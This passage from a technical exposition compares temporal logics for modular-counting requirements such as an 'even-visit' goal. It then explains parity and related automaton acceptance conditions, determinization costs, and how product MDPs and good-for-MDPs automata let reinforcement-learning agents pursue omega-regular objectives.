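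Leucker and Sánchez instead allow regular expressions inside temporal formulas. Their regular linear temporal logic has a repetition operator with three parts: a condition that must hold now, a regular expression for how long to wait before checking it again, and a condition under which the checking may stop. For even steps, the condition is $p$, the wait is $\mathit{true};\mathit{true}$, and the checking never stops. The formula $E$ built in this way satisfies

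$$E\;=\;p\wedge\big((\mathit{true};\mathit{true})\,;E\big),$$

so $p$ holds now, and two steps later $E$ holds again. This logic expresses all omega-regular sets, and satisfiability is PSPACE-complete.

Linear dynamic logic (LDL) gives the shortest formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi introduced it, and Faymonville and Zimmermann (2015), in *Parametric Linear Dynamic Logic*, use it on infinite traces. It has two operators built from a regular expression $r$. $[r]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every stretch of steps that matches $r$, and $\langle r\rangle\varphi$ means that it holds after at least one. With $\mathit{tt}$ for a step with any label set, the goal is

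$$[(\mathit{tt};\mathit{tt})^*]\,p,$$

or "after any number of pairs of steps, $p$". The even-visit requirement takes one line:

$$[(\mathit{tt};\mathit{tt})^*]\langle(\mathit{tt};\mathit{tt})^*\rangle\,p\;\;\wedge\;\;\langle(\mathit{tt};\mathit{tt})^*\rangle[\mathit{tt};(\mathit{tt};\mathit{tt})^*]\,\neg p.$$

The left half is true when, from every even position, some even number of steps leads to a visit, so there are infinitely many even visits. The right half is true when, from some even position, no odd number of steps leads to a visit, so there are only finitely many odd visits. LDL also defines exactly the omega-regular sets. Faymonville and Zimmermann show that checking whether all runs of a system meet an LDL formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL, even when the formula may contain adjustable time limits.

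Hardware engineers have long had languages that combine regular expressions with LTL. Intel's ForSpec is one, and another is the industry's standard Property Specification Language (PSL), which allows arbitrary combinations of the two. Leucker and Sánchez present their logic as a part of PSL whose satisfiability can be checked efficiently. The complexity of the full language was still a research question at the time.

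Grammar operators, regular linear temporal logic and LDL can express more than LTL but stay in its worst-case complexity class. Only unrestricted quantification over labels has a much higher worst-case complexity.

### How often do real requirements need modular counting?

Leucker and Sánchez write that LTL's limitation "seems to surface in practice", and Faymonville and Zimmermann call it a serious drawback because hardware specifications commonly use regular patterns. *LTL over Integer Periodicity Constraints* points to calendars and database access control, where a permission might apply only on certain days, and proposes extending LTL with such constraints while staying in PSPACE. These judgments come from people who design richer logics, so a count over a large collection of real requirements would be better evidence.

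Many requirements that seem to need counting don't. If two robots must take turns in a corridor and each has its own label, LTL can say that after one robot's turn the other's comes next, because the trace shows whose turn it was. LTL can also express a check that must happen every ten steps and at no other time, since each check fixes the time of the next. It can't express the periodic check only when the requirement allows extra checks in between, as in Wolper's motivating case.

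Similarly, "Transmit only in every fourth time slot" is outside LTL if the only label is *transmit*. But a device that follows such a schedule must have access to a clock, and if the designer uses that clock to add a label *slot* that holds in every fourth time slot, the requirement is $G(\mathit{transmit}\to\mathit{slot})$. LTL can also express access rules for Mondays if the trace contains the day of the week. A clock label is often enough for requirements tied to time, and the designer can keep using LTL and its tools.

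Wu shows that, on infinite traces, LTL with operators that count positions modulo any fixed number can express a goal if and only if, for some number $d$, the goal passes the aperiodicity test for all sequences whose length is a multiple of $d$. The goal "the station at every even step" passes with $d=2$, because sequences of even length never swap the two states.

A requirement that counts events can fail for every $d$. Suppose that the robot must carry out an inspection on its first, third, fifth and every later odd-numbered visit to the station, and may do so on the others. Let $u$ be a visit with an inspection followed by $d-1$ blank steps. Its length is $d$, and each repetition switches between "inspection compulsory on the next visit" and "inspection optional". No clock label helps here, because the robot can arrive at any time. The designer would need a label that records whether the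 number of visits so far is even, or a language that can count them. In LDL, with $i$ for the inspection, the requirement is

$$[((\neg p)^*;p;(\neg p)^*;p)^*;(\neg p)^*]\,(p\to i).$$

The regular expression matches every stretch with an even number of visits, so the formula requires an inspection whenever the next step is an odd-numbered visit.

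## What is the parity condition, and is it beyond LTL?

Each transition in a parity automaton has a number called its priority. A run is accepting if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Priorities that occur only finitely often do not affect acceptance, however large they are.

LTL can express the parity condition, which does not involve counting despite its name. Parity automata can recognise requirements beyond LTL, including the even-visit requirement, but only because their states can be used to count.

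### Two meanings of "parity"

"Parity" in the name refers to whether the largest recurring priority is even or odd. Checking whether the number of steps or visits is even is a different problem, called modular counting. The two are easy to confuse, partly because circuit theory uses "parity" for modular counting, where the parity function is 1 when the input contains an odd number of ones.

Priorities only rank events, and "even" and "odd" mark them as good or bad, so adding 2 to every priority doesn't change the condition. With priorities 1, 2 and 3, we could instead call the transitions grey, green and red, and require green infinitely often and red only finitely often.

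Now suppose that the trace shows the priorities, so that each step carries exactly one of the labels 1, 2 and 3. The parity condition is then a short LTL formula:

$$GF\,2\;\wedge\;FG\,\neg 3.$$

Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, give the general formula. If $c_k$ is the label for priority $k$ and $d$ is the largest priority, it is

$$\bigvee_{k\ \text{even},\ k\le d}\Big(GF\,c_k\;\wedge\;FG\,\neg(c_{k+1}\vee\cdots\vee c_d)\Big).$$

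There is one part for each even priority $k$. It is true if $k$ occurs infinitely often and every larger priority only finitely often. (For $k=d$ there is no larger priority, and only $GF\,c_d$ remains.)

The formula has no "next" operator, so repeating a step several times in a row does not change whether the formula holds. The condition also passes the aperiodicity test from the previous section. For any finite sequence $u$ of priorities, $u$ and $uu$ have the same largest priority, so replacing one with the other never changes whether the condition holds.

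Papers differ in their conventions. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, use the smallest recurring priority instead of the largest. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, require the largest to be odd. Subtracting every priority from a large enough even number converts the smallest-priority convention to the largest-priority one, because it reverses the order but keeps even numbers even. Adding 1 to every priority converts the odd convention to the even one.

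### The automaton for the even-visit requirement

The even-visit requirement needs an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd". The automaton starts in "even" and switches states at every step, whatever the label set is.

| State | Label set | Next state | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | contains $p$ | odd | 2 |
| even | does not contain $p$ | odd | 1 |
| odd | contains $p$ | even | 3 |
| odd | does not contain $p$ | even | 1 |

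A visit at an even step thus has priority 2, a visit at an odd step has priority 3, and every other step has priority 1. The largest recurring priority is 2 exactly when the robot makes infinitely many visits at even steps and finitely many at odd steps.

Three robots move through the building with the home, corridor, station and stairwell. The first leaves home too early, at step 3, and after that leaves only at even steps. The second never waits. The third visits the station once and then stays at home forever.

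| Visits to the station | Priorities from step 0 | Largest recurring priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, … | 1 1 2 1 1 3 1 1 2 1 1 1 2 1 1 1 2 … | 2 | accept |
| 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, … | 1 1 2 1 1 3 1 1 2 1 1 3 1 1 2 … | 3 | reject |
| 2 only | 1 1 2 1 1 1 1 1 1 … | 1 | reject |

The first robot's early departure produces a single 3, at step 5, which does not affect the result. The always-walking robot makes as many even visits as odd ones in the long run, but it visits 3s infinitely often.

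The automaton does all its modular counting in its two states. The priorities act like a visible clock, with 2 marking the visits on a tick and 3 marking the visits between ticks. The formula $GF\,2\wedge FG\,\neg 3$ therefore expresses the even-visit requirement when the priorities are visible, but LTL cannot compute the priorities from $p$ alone. If a deterministic parity automaton does no modular counting in its states, its requirement can be expressed in LTL, because the translation by Boker and colleagues turns the automaton into a formula.

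Many papers put priorities on states instead of transitions. The automaton above would then need four states, because each state would also have to record the priority of the last step.

### Why a deterministic Büchi automaton is not enough

A Büchi condition is a parity condition with priorities 1 and 2, where the accepting transitions have priority 2. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express the even-visit requirement because they cannot express "only finitely often". The proof resembles the earlier one for a robot that eventually stays at home.

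The proof starts with a trace that has visits at every even step and at no odd step. After each accepting transition, it adds one visit at a later odd step, just as the earlier proof added a one-step departure from home. The automaton then accepts a trace with infinitely many visits at odd steps, which it should reject. Finkbeiner (2011), in *Automata, Games and Verification*, gives this argument for sequences over a two-letter alphabet in which one letter occurs only finitely often.

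The Büchi condition fails because it accepts any run with infinitely many good events, no matter how many bad events occur. In the parity automaton, each added odd visit has priority 3, and infinitely many 3s override any number of 2s.

Priorities 0 and 1 are not enough either. They give the co-Büchi condition, under which transitions with priority 1 may occur only finitely often. A deterministic co-Büchi automaton can express "home from some point on" with a single state, by giving priority 0 to steps at home and priority 1 to all others. For the even-visit requirement, we can reverse the earlier argument. The automaton must reject a trace with no visits, so it takes a transition with priority 1 at some point. If we add an even visit after that transition, the trace still has only finitely many visits, so another transition with priority 1 must follow. Repeating this forever gives a trace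 with infinitely many even visits and no odd ones, which the automaton wrongly rejects. The even-visit requirement therefore needs at least three priorities.

### Co-Büchi, Rabin, Streett and Muller conditions

Like parity, several other common acceptance conditions depend only on which transitions the run takes infinitely often. Rabin and Streett conditions, for example, use a list of pairs, each with a red set and a green set of transitions.

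| Condition | Requirement on the run | Relation to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | some marked transition recurs | parity with priorities 1 and 2 |
| co-Büchi | no marked transition recurs | parity with priorities 0 and 1 |
| Rabin | for at least one pair, something green recurs and nothing red does | includes parity |
| Streett | for every pair, something green recurs or nothing red does | includes parity |
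| Muller | the set of all recurring transitions is on a given list | includes all the others |

A parity condition is equivalent to a Rabin condition with one pair for each even priority $k$, where transitions of priority $k$ are green and those of any larger priority are red. Each pair corresponds to one part of the LTL formula. The even-visit requirement needs a single pair, with 2 as green and 3 as red. As Kiefer and colleagues point out, the Streett version of such a condition needs two pairs, one to require infinitely many 2s and one to forbid infinitely many 3s.

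The complement of a Rabin condition is a Streett condition, and vice versa. The complement of a parity condition is another parity condition, since adding 1 to every priority swaps success and failure. If the automaton for the even-visit requirement uses priorities 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, it accepts exactly the traces that violate the requirement.

On a fixed set of automaton states, Rabin conditions can express more than parity conditions. In an example adapted from Hahn and colleagues, a robot's lamp must eventually stay on forever or stay off forever. The automaton has two states, which record whether the lamp was last on or off, and the acceptance condition is on the states. Two Rabin pairs are enough, one with "on" as green and "off" as red, and one with the colours swapped. No assignment of priorities works, because staying in either state forever must succeed, so both states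 need even priorities, but then switching the lamp forever would also succeed.

A third state solves the problem. If the priorities are on the transitions, the original two states are enough for parity, with priority 1 for a switch of the lamp and 0 for every other step. A Rabin automaton then needs only one state. The difference can be much larger, because translating a Rabin condition into a parity condition can multiply the number of states by a factorial. One standard translation tracks a changing order of the Rabin pairs, and $k$ pairs have $k!$ possible orders.

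### McNaughton's theorem and its cost

McNaughton proved in 1966 that deterministic Muller automata recognise exactly the omega-regular sets. Deterministic parity, Rabin and Streett automata recognise the same sets. So every omega-regular requirement has a deterministic parity automaton, whether or not LTL can express it.

Making a Büchi automaton deterministic is harder than making an automaton on finite sequences deterministic, where it is enough to track the set of states the automaton could be in. On infinite traces, this loses information. Take the nondeterministic automaton for "home from some point on", which stays in "roaming" until it guesses that the robot has settled. If the robot alternates between three steps at home and one step away, then during each stay some run takes the accepting loop. Each of those runs fails when the robot leaves, so no single run takes the loop infinitely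 often. The set of possible states does not show whether a run from an earlier stay has survived.

Safra solved this in 1988 by keeping a tree of such sets, in which each node follows some of the possible runs. When a node disappears, its runs have either failed or merged into others. According to *Buchi Determinization Made Tighter* (2014), McNaughton's original construction causes a doubly exponential increase in size, while Safra's turns a Büchi automaton with $n$ states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with at most $12^n n^{2n}$ states and $n$ pairs. Piterman improved the construction in *From Nondeterministic Büchi and Streett Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2007) by renaming the nodes of the tree as it changes, which produces a parity automaton with at most $2n^n n!$ states and $2n$ priorities.

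For a Büchi automaton with five states, Safra's bound is about 2.4 trillion states and Piterman's is 750,000. No method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case, because some Büchi automata with $n$ states need roughly $(1.64n)^n$ states when converted to deterministic Rabin automata. The same bound applies to deterministic parity automata, since each of them is a Rabin automaton with the same states.

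The worst-case bound can be far larger than a particular requirement needs. Piterman's bound is 16 states for the two-state automaton for "home from some point on", but one state is enough. *Determinization of Büchi Automata* (2019) points out that Safra's trees are also awkward to implement, and gives a simpler construction that produces parity automata directly.

### Why parity is convenient for control

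In a finite MDP with priorities on its states or transitions, some positional policy maximises the probability of meeting the parity condition, so the agent needs neither memory nor randomness. Chatterjee and Henzinger list this result in their survey.

Suppose a robot alternates between two loops through the same room. The largest priority in the combined loop is also the largest priority in one of the two. If alternating succeeds, repeating that loop also succeeds, so the robot doesn't need to remember which loop it took last.

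When the environment is random, end components replace loops. An end component is a part of the MDP in which the agent can stay forever while visiting all of it. Under any policy, the transitions that the agent takes infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component is good if its largest priority is even. A positional policy can then work as follows.

- Inside a good end component, the agent always chooses an action that keeps it inside and has some chance of bringing it closer to a transition with the largest priority. It takes such transitions infinitely often with probability 1.
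- If two good end components overlap, their union is also good, because its largest priority comes from one of them. The agent can treat them as one.
- Everywhere else, the agent maximises its probability of reaching a good end component, for which the current state is enough.

The same holds for an agent that wants to violate the condition, because the complement of a parity condition is also a parity condition. It also holds when one agent tries to meet the condition and another tries to prevent it. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) uses the theorem that both agents have optimal positional policies in finite games with random transitions.

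A deterministic policy may need memory to satisfy a Streett condition. Suppose a hall leads to a station and a charger, both of which lead only back to the hall, and a robot must visit both the station and the charger infinitely often. A positional policy always makes the same choice in the hall, so it never visits one of them. One bit of memory is enough to alternate. The robot can also toss a coin whenever it is in the hall, which takes it to both places infinitely often with probability 1. *Trading memory for randomness* (Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger, 2004) shows that randomness can always replace memory in finite MDPs for every Muller condition, and therefore for every Streett condition.

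A parity automaton for the same goal stores the bit in its own state. It can have one state for "station next" and one for "charger next", and give priority 2 to a visit that matches the state and priority 1 to everything else. The best action then depends only on the robot's location and the automaton's state.

Rabin conditions also have optimal positional policies, but their complements, Streett conditions, may not. This difference rules out a direct translation of Rabin conditions into ordinary rewards.

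The number of priorities affects how hard it is to compute a policy. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for environments whose transition probabilities are uncertain. It decides whether the agent can guarantee success with probability 1 even in the worst case the uncertainty allows. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of priorities is fixed, and in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster, if it is not.

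Positional policies are not always enough if the MDP has infinitely many states. Kiefer and colleagues prove this with priorities 1, 2 and 3, the same ones as in the even-visit requirement. In their example, the agent climbs an infinite ladder of states with priority 1. It can leave from any rung through a state with priority 2 and then returns to the bottom, but it may pass through a state with priority 3 on the way. This risk is smaller on higher rungs, so an agent that climbs one rung further on each round can succeed with probability 1. For example, if the risk on round $i$ is $2^{-i}$, the expected number of 3s over the whole run is 1. An agent with finite memory either stays on the ladder forever or faces a risk that never falls below some fixed level, so it succeeds with probability 0.

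Adding another goal can also make memory or randomness necessary again, even in a finite MDP. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, consider an agent that must meet a parity condition and also earn a positive average reward. Some memoryless policy is still optimal, but it may have to randomise. Without randomness, the agent may need exponentially many memory states in the size of the MDP. If the average only has to be at least zero, the agent may need infinite memory. For example, a robot that gets a reward of −1 for each required visit and 0 otherwise can keep its average at zero only by making its visits ever rarer.

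The theorem for finite MDPs assumes that each state or transition has a fixed priority. The four-room building doesn't meet this assumption, because arriving at the station has priority 2 at an even step and priority 3 at an odd one. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier observation that no memoryless policy can meet the even-visit requirement there. If we split each of the four states into an even and an odd copy, every arrival has a fixed priority. A positional policy then succeeds with certainty by walking from home when the step is even and waiting there when it is odd.

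## How does an automaton let the agent pursue the goal?

Splitting each room of the building into an even and an odd copy was a simple case of a general construction, the product of an MDP and an automaton. The product has one state for every pair of an environment state and an automaton state. An agent that sees the pair can base its choices on what the automaton has recorded about the past.

### The product, step by step

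Take an MDP with states $S$, start state $s_0$, actions $A$, transition function $T$ and labelling function $L$, and a deterministic automaton with states $Q$ and start state $q_0$. Write $\delta(q,\ell)$ for the state that the automaton enters when it reads the label set $\ell$ in state $q$. The product has the states $S\times Q$, the start state $(s_0,q_0)$ and the same actions $A$. When the agent takes action $a$ in $(s,q)$, the automaton always moves to $\delta(q,L(s))$, and only the environment's next state is left to chance. The product therefore moves to each possible pair with the probability that the environment gives to $s'$:

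$$\Pr\big[(s,q)\xrightarrow{\;a\;}(s',\,\delta(q,L(s)))\big]\;=\;T(s,a)(s').$$

Every other pair has probability 0.

One step of a run goes like this:

1. The agent sees $(s,q)$ and chooses an action $a$.
2. The automaton reads the label set $L(s)$ of the current state and moves to $q'$.
3. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $T(s,a)(s')$.
4. The run continues from $(s',q')$. The step has the priority of the transition that the automaton has just taken.

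All the randomness comes from the environment, and the automaton updates its state according to what happens there. Every run of the MDP therefore corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. A policy's probability of satisfying the objective in the environment is thus equal to its probability of meeting the parity condition on the product.

### A robot that has to remember one bit

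This is easier to see in a smaller environment than the building. The robot starts in B at step 0. From B, it can take two routes to the station A. "Direct" takes one step, and "detour" goes through C and takes two. From A, the robot always returns to B. Only A has the label $p$, and every move is deterministic.

If the robot always goes direct, it visits the station at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, all odd. If it always takes the detour, it visits at steps 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on, and every second visit is odd. Both policies fail the even-visit requirement.

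Choosing at random in B does not help. Suppose the robot takes the direct route with probability $d$, strictly between 0 and 1, each time it is in B. The direct route leads to an odd visit if the robot is in B at an even step, and the detour does if the step is odd. The next visit is therefore odd with probability at least $\min(d,1-d)$, whatever the robot has done so far. This bound is positive and constant, so the robot makes infinitely many odd visits with probability 1. Every memoryless policy, randomised or not, therefore has a satisfaction probability of 0.

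Now combine this environment with the two-state parity automaton for the requirement. The product has six states:

| Product state | Action | Next state | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B, even) | direct | (A, odd) | 1 |
| (B, even) | detour | (C, odd) | 1 |
| (B, odd) | direct | (A, even) | 1 |
| (B, odd) | detour | (C, even) | 1 |
| (C, even) | go on | (A, odd) | 1 |
| (C, odd) | go on | (A, even) | 1 |
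| (A, even) | return | (B, odd) | 2 |
| (A, odd) | return | (B, even) | 3 |

The policy "detour in (B, even), direct in (B, odd)" takes the robot through B, C, A, B, A, B, A and so on. The robot visits the station at every even step from step 2 on and never at an odd step, so the policy's satisfaction probability is 1. The robot is in (B, even) only at step 0, so it takes the detour once and goes direct every time after that.

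This policy is positional on the product because it always takes the same action in the same product state. In the environment alone it needs memory, since the robot acts differently in B at different times. Hahn, Perez and colleagues note in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* that any policy that is memoryless on the product may need memory in the environment. The memory is always finite because it is just the automaton's current state, which here takes one bit to store.

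The same holds for every omega-regular goal. The goal depends on the whole trace, but the state of a deterministic automaton holds everything about the past that can still affect acceptance. On the product, the goal is just a condition on which transitions must recur and which must not. The robot, for example, must leave (A, even) infinitely often and (A, odd) only finitely often.

### Training without a formula

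None of these steps uses a formula, so training works the same whether or not the goal has one. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for learning omega-regular goals that accepts an automaton directly. Users who prefer LTL can first translate the formula with an external program. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also presents automata as a way to specify behaviour in their own right.

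The designer can run the automaton alongside the environment and update its state after every step, without writing out the product or knowing the environment's probabilities. Mungojerrie does this during learning. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) likewise computes product states only when its algorithm needs them, which also works for environments with continuous state spaces. The designer still needs to supply the labels, such as whether the robot is at the station, because the automaton uses them as input.

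### Accepting end components

A good end component, one whose largest priority is even, is usually called an "accepting end component". Two end components can have the same states but include different actions.

The robot's product has six end components. Two of them are small loops on the direct route:

- (B, even) and (A, odd), with largest priority 3;
- (B, odd) and (A, even), with largest priority 2.

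The other four end components contain all six product states. Each includes the detour in both copies of B, and they differ in whether they also include the direct route in one copy, both or neither. All four contain the transition with priority 3. The loop between (B, odd) and (A, even) is therefore the only accepting end component, and the successful policy uses its one detour to reach it.

In any finite product, the best satisfaction probability equals the best chance of reaching an accepting end component:

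$$\max_\pi\ \Pr{}_\pi(\text{goal})\;=\;\max_\pi\ \Pr{}_\pi(\text{reach an accepting end component}).$$

The left side is at most the right side because a run that meets the goal ends up, with probability 1, in an accepting end component. An agent that reaches such a component can stay there and meet the goal with probability 1, so the two sides are equal.

The endless requirement has thus been reduced to reaching a place. The robot can do this with probability 1, since the detour always works. Suppose instead that the robot were first dropped into the environment, landing in B with probability 0.8 and in a pit with probability 0.2. The best satisfaction probability would then be 0.8, and nothing the robot did later could raise it.

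If the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find the accepting end components from the graph of possible transitions and then compute the highest probability of reaching them, for example by linear programming. Hahn and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the environment is unknown. A learning agent needs rewards that lead it to an accepting end component nobody has identified in advance.

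The parity condition makes accepting end components harder to find. The robot's whole product is an end component that is not accepting, because its largest priority is 3, but it contains one that is. To find it, the algorithm has to remove the transitions with priority 3 and search what remains. Under a Büchi condition, an end component is accepting if it contains at least one accepting transition. Any larger end component that contains it is therefore also accepting, so the algorithm only needs to check the largest ones. Büchi conditions are also easier to turn into rewards. But no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises the even-visit requirement, so a Büchi automaton for it must be nondeterministic.

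### Who makes the automaton's choices?

When a nondeterministic automaton offers several next states, the agent usually chooses among them during the run. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) define a product in which each action is a pair $(a,q')$. The agent chooses $a$ for the environment and $q'$ from the next states that the automaton allows.

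A run on this product succeeds only if the agent also picks an accepting run of the automaton. The agent's maximum probability of success on the product therefore never exceeds the true maximum probability of satisfying the objective, but it can be lower when the right choice depends on the rest of the trace.

In an extreme example from the same paper, the automaton has to predict whether the next letter will be $a$ or $b$. It accepts every trace because each trace has a run that predicts every letter correctly. If a fair coin chooses the letters, the chance of $n$ correct predictions in a row is $2^{-n}$, so the chance of success on the product is 0, even though every trace meets the goal.

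Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova (2022) give a milder case in *On Good-for-MDPs Automata*. The environment produces one $a$ and then, by chance, either $a$ forever or $b$ forever. The goal allows both traces, but the automaton must enter either a branch for $a$ or a branch for $b$ as it reads the first letter, before the continuation is determined. The agent does best by picking the branch for the likelier continuation, which gives a success probability of 2/3 instead of 1.

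### Limit-deterministic automata

The automaton in the last example is deterministic after its one choice, which makes it a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. The states of such an automaton are split into an initial part, which may contain choices but has no accepting transitions, and an accepting part, which is deterministic and which a run never leaves. These automata recognise all omega-regular sets. Vardi observed in 1985 that restricted nondeterminism of this kind can be enough for systems with random behaviour.

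As the 2/3 example shows, limit-determinism alone doesn't guarantee the right probability. The probability is wrong there because the agent has to choose at the first step. It would lose nothing if it could wait until the environment had settled.

An automaton for the even-visit requirement can offer that option. In its initial part, it only tracks whether the step number is even or odd. At any step, the agent may commit to no more odd visits, and from then on the automaton checks that the robot makes none.

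| State | Label set | Next state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, waiting | any | odd, waiting *or* odd, committed | no |
| odd, waiting | any | even, waiting *or* even, committed | no |
| even, committed | contains $p$ | odd, committed | yes |
| even, committed | does not contain $p$ | odd, committed | no |
| odd, committed | contains $p$ | trap | no |
| odd, committed | does not contain $p$ | even, committed | no |
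| trap | any | trap | no |

A trace that meets the requirement has a last odd visit or none at all. A run that commits after that visit never enters the trap, and it takes an accepting transition at each of the infinitely many later even visits. Conversely, an accepting run must commit at some point, avoid the trap and contain infinitely many even visits, so its trace meets the requirement.

The trap has to be permanent. If an odd visit only sent the run back to waiting, a robot that alternated between even and odd visits could commit again after each odd visit. The run would take infinitely many accepting transitions, and the automaton would accept a trace it should reject.

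The agent can choose when to commit without reducing its probability of satisfying the objective. Under an optimal positional policy on the product with the parity automaton, the agent can wait until it reaches an accepting end component of the product. It will make no more odd visits as long as it stays inside, so it can then commit safely. This argument works for every finite MDP, not just the robot example.

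With this automaton the robot's product has 15 states instead of six, and in B the robot has up to four options, since it chooses both a route and whether to commit. One optimal policy takes the detour and commits at step 0, then always goes direct from (B, odd, committed). Committing that early is harmless if the robot already knows what to do, but it hurts a robot that is still exploring. If the robot picks its route at random with equal probabilities, every trip after the commitment has a 0.5 chance of ending in an odd visit and so in the trap. The chance of avoiding the trap for ten trips is less than one in a thousand.

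*Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* gives a construction for LTL goals that works on the same principle. The initial part tracks what the rest of the trace must satisfy. When the agent jumps to the accepting part, it selects the subformulas beginning with $G$ that it expects to hold from then on, and the accepting part checks this selection. Because the agent can postpone the jump, these automata give the correct probabilities on every finite MDP.

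### Good-for-MDPs automata

An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run on the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the objective. Hahn and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) presents the definition as a game between a player and nature, in which the automaton's choices must not prevent the player from maximising the probability of an accepting run.

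Deterministic automata are good for MDPs, and so are limit-deterministic automata like the one above. Another class is the good-for-games, or history-deterministic, automata, whose choices can be resolved from the past even if an opponent picks every letter of the trace. This condition is stricter than being good for MDPs, because an opponent can exploit a single bad choice immediately, whereas a random environment with finitely many states eventually settles into an end component and keeps repeating the same situations. Schewe and colleagues describe this repetition as giving the automaton unlimited further chances to choose correctly. The stricter condition also limits expressive power. Good-for-games Büchi automata recognise only the languages that deterministic Büchi automata recognise, so none of them can express the even-visit requirement.

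Schewe and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for deciding whether a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs, and they prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard. They also show that it is enough to consider environments in which the agent has no choice of action and the goal holds with probability 1. If an automaton gives too low a probability of achieving the goal in any environment, it does so in one of these. Deterministic automata are always good for MDPs, but users of Mungojerrie must make sure themselves that any nondeterministic automaton they supply is too.

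### How large are these automata?

For the even-visit requirement, the deterministic parity automaton is the smallest, with two states compared with five. For other requirements, it is often larger than the alternatives. The table shows the worst-case bounds for converting a Büchi automaton with $n$ states.

| Type of automaton | States, at most | For $n=5$ | Next states to choose from, at most |
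|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic parity (Piterman) | $2n^n n!$ | 750,000 | 1 |
| limit-deterministic Büchi | $2^n+3^n$ | 275 | $2^n$ |
| slim Büchi | $3^n$ | 243 | 2 |

Both Büchi constructions track the set of states that the original automaton could be in, and mark those that some run has reached through an accepting transition since the marks were last cleared. When every state in the set is marked, the new automaton takes an accepting transition and clears the marks. Runs that will never accept again can block this forever, so the agent has to discard them. In the limit-deterministic version, the agent chooses once which subset of states to keep, and there can be exponentially many subsets. Slim automata, which Hahn and colleagues introduced in 2019, give the agent only two options at each step: carry on or keep only the marked states.

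Translating an LTL formula into a deterministic parity automaton or a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can produce an automaton doubly exponential in the formula's length. For some fragments of LTL, Sickert and colleagues report that the limit-deterministic automaton is only singly exponential, while the deterministic Rabin automaton is still doubly exponential. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) convert a limit-deterministic automaton into a deterministic parity automaton with a single exponential increase in size.

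How much an agent's choices can save depends on whether it gets another try. Suppose that each step brings a visit, an alarm or neither, and consider two goals:

- infinitely often, an alarm sounds exactly $n$ steps after a visit, with no other alarm in between;
- the first alarm sounds exactly $n$ steps after a visit.

For the recurring alarm, Schewe and colleagues construct a good-for-MDPs automaton with $n+2$ states. At each visit, the agent may bet that an alarm will follow in $n$ steps. A wrong bet only sends the automaton back to its start, and in an end component where the pattern can occur, infinitely many bets succeed with probability 1. A deterministic Büchi automaton must track the recent visits, which takes at least $2^{n-1}$ states. For $n=20$, the good-for-MDPs automaton has 22 states, while the deterministic one needs at least 524,288. For the first alarm, $n+2$ states are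 also enough for an ordinary nondeterministic automaton, but the agent has only one chance to bet, so a good-for-MDPs automaton needs at least $2^n$ states, or more than a million for $n=20$.

Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, use the same idea for any goal that requires a finite pattern to recur forever. They take an automaton that recognises the pattern, let it return to its start state at any time, and make the transition that completes the pattern accepting. For the goal "infinitely often, $a$ and ten steps later $b$", the resulting automaton has 11 states. The two general constructions they compare it with still have 1,024 and 514 states after a reduction step. For such goals the agent doesn't have to learn the automaton's choices, because making them at random gives an accepting run with probability 1.

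Their construction also covers patterns that LTL cannot express, such as "infinitely often, a stay at the station lasts an odd number of steps". It does not cover the even-visit requirement, under which something must also stop happening.

Good-for-games Büchi automata reduce size much less, since they can be at most quadratically smaller than equivalent deterministic ones. For years nobody knew whether they could be smaller at all. *History-Deterministic Büchi Automata are Succinct* (Casares, Prakash and Thejaswini, 2026) showed that they can, with a 65-state automaton that is smaller than every equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton.

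### Equivalent automata can teach differently

Two good-for-MDPs automata for the same goal give the same optimal satisfaction probability in every finite MDP. But an agent that learns by trial and error may find a good policy with one and not the other, because early in training it makes the automaton's choices more or less at random.

Mungojerrie's developers compared two automata for the goal $(FG\,x)\vee(GF\,y)$, "$x$ from some point on, or $y$ infinitely often". In one, the agent cannot take back a commitment to "$x$ from now on". In the other, it can make that commitment, fail to keep it, and still succeed through $y$. The goal allows this because $y$ can still occur infinitely often after $x$ stops holding.

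The test environment had 108 states in which the agent makes a decision, arranged in two long chains. In one chain, the agent sees mostly $x$ for a long time, but in the end only $y$. The other chain is the reverse. The agent enters one of the chains at random. It learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and gradually comes to prefer the best one. After 2,000 episodes with the forgiving automaton, Q-learning reliably found a policy with a satisfaction probability of 1. With the other automaton, most of the learned policies reached only 0.5, as one would expect if the agent had learned to succeed in just one of the two chains.

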